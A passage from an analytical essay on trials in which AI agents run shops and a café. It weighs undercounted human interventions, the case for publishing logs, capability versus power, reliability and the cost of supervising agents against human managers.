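The survey in the same paper gives the human role in the AI Village as "Setup-only" and in Project Vend as "Monitoring", but both labels understate how much people helped. Binksmith redirected the Village agents in the middle of the task. In the office shop, Andon Labs staff did the restocking, a person reviewed each purchase, and the project's overseers had to step in after the election. One of the paper's co-authors, Shoshannah Tekofsky, works at AI Digest, so lack of access can't fully explain the understatement. Without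 a record kept at the time, even careful researchers will probably undercount interventions.

Full transcripts would let outsiders check such things. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that logs contain information that results can't provide, though it doesn't claim that reading them is enough. For example, a chart of the office shop's profitable weeks would look the same whether Claudius had learned to buy sensibly or a reviewer had kept refusing bad orders.

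Releasing full records is harder for a shop than for an app. Luna's logs contain months of messages about an employee who was later dismissed and who didn't agree to have them published. Andon Labs could remove names, or let a few outside researchers read the originals under a confidentiality agreement. A list of interventions with dates and reasons would raise fewer privacy problems and be enough to settle most questions about who made which decision.

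### Capability and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the open-world paper, offered one way to read such evidence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change the world around it. People can build a very capable system and still decide how much power to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow, because businesses need reliable systems and laws and institutions take time to change.

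The agents had only the power that people gave them, and people could take it back. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on the day of the Village's second event, so the agent dropped out, although the model was as capable as the day before. After the muddled election in the office shop, the overseers took back control.

Reliability has also been an obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues cite research that found agents' average accuracy has improved much faster than their reliability. A café needs bread every morning, so an agent that orders it correctly 95% of the time would still leave the kitchen short on about 18 days a year.

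Law and institutions have slowed the agents less than one might expect. Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm rather than San Francisco, where food permits would have taken months, but those permits delay human owners too. A company signed the lease and the employment contracts, and after that most of Mona's daily decisions needed nobody's permission. The legal obstacles come mainly at the start, and any company willing to accept the liability can get past them.

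Capability and power also seem to be linked in practice, because people give an agent more freedom once it seems able to use it. In 2025 a person reviewed everything Claudius bought, but by 2026 the agents in the same shop were buying from Amazon through a browser. People sometimes give agents this freedom without good evidence. The newsroom's agent was allowed to spend up to $80 at a time and still ended the trial in debt. These cases weaken the hope that power will stay far behind capability. However, Andon Labs and its hosts are unusually keen to see what happens, and an ordinary shopkeeper would probably be slower to let an agent spend money.

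### Whether agents are already good enough

The opposite view is that agents can already find people and money, their remaining faults are shrinking, and businesses will use them long before they are perfect. Petersson comes close to this view. Lichtenberg reports him saying that agents run real businesses with no human decision-maker, and that the danger to existing companies will come from new ones with almost no people. Anthropic's forecast about AI middle managers rests partly on the same idea, that an agent only has to match a person's performance at a lower cost.

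The claim about decision-makers is too strong. A board of Andon Labs staff approves Luna's large investments and new policies, and people blocked a doubtful hire by insisting on a reference. Petersson is more cautious elsewhere in the same report, where he says that the agents do best in simple operations such as vending and that the café and the shop are messier.

Agents have found people to help fairly easily when the work was paid, short or a novelty, but only their operators have readily given them money. Luna's $100,000 came from the founders before the shop had sold anything. Strangers have provided much less. The Village's 2026 fundraiser raised $510, and the 15 online businesses in the December trial made 12 sales in total.

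The argument that an agent needn't be perfect is stronger, but it depends on how much supervision the agent needs and how much money its mistakes lose. Suppose a human manager costs $6,000 a month, the model costs $1,300, and a person who supervises the agent costs $60 an hour. The agent is cheaper as long as it needs less than ($6,000 − $1,300) ÷ $60, or about 78 hours of supervision a month. More than two and a half hours a day is a lot of help. But every extra $1,000 a month in waste or lost sales reduces the limit by about 17 hours. Andon Labs hasn't published the supervision hours for the shop or the café, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

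Defenders of the agents can also point out that many human executives never handle stock. The head of a supermarket chain doesn't fill shelves, but nobody concludes that the head does nothing. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the trials because people did the physical work.

It doesn't excuse the missing bread, because Luna and Mona had the store manager's job, in places with two or three employees. The head of a chain has store managers and buyers who notice when a delivery hasn't come. An executive can also lose their job or be taken to court for a bad decision, whereas the founders of Andon Labs are accountable for Luna's.

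A fairer comparison would be with a person managing a small café from another city. That person would also depend on the baristas to tell them what was on the shelf, and might not know that the sign outside was too small. Andon Labs could hire an experienced café manager to work remotely for a few months, with Mona's budget and only Mona's email, Slack and records. If the manager also missed the bread deadlines, the cause would probably be distance or poor tools; otherwise, it would more likely be the model.
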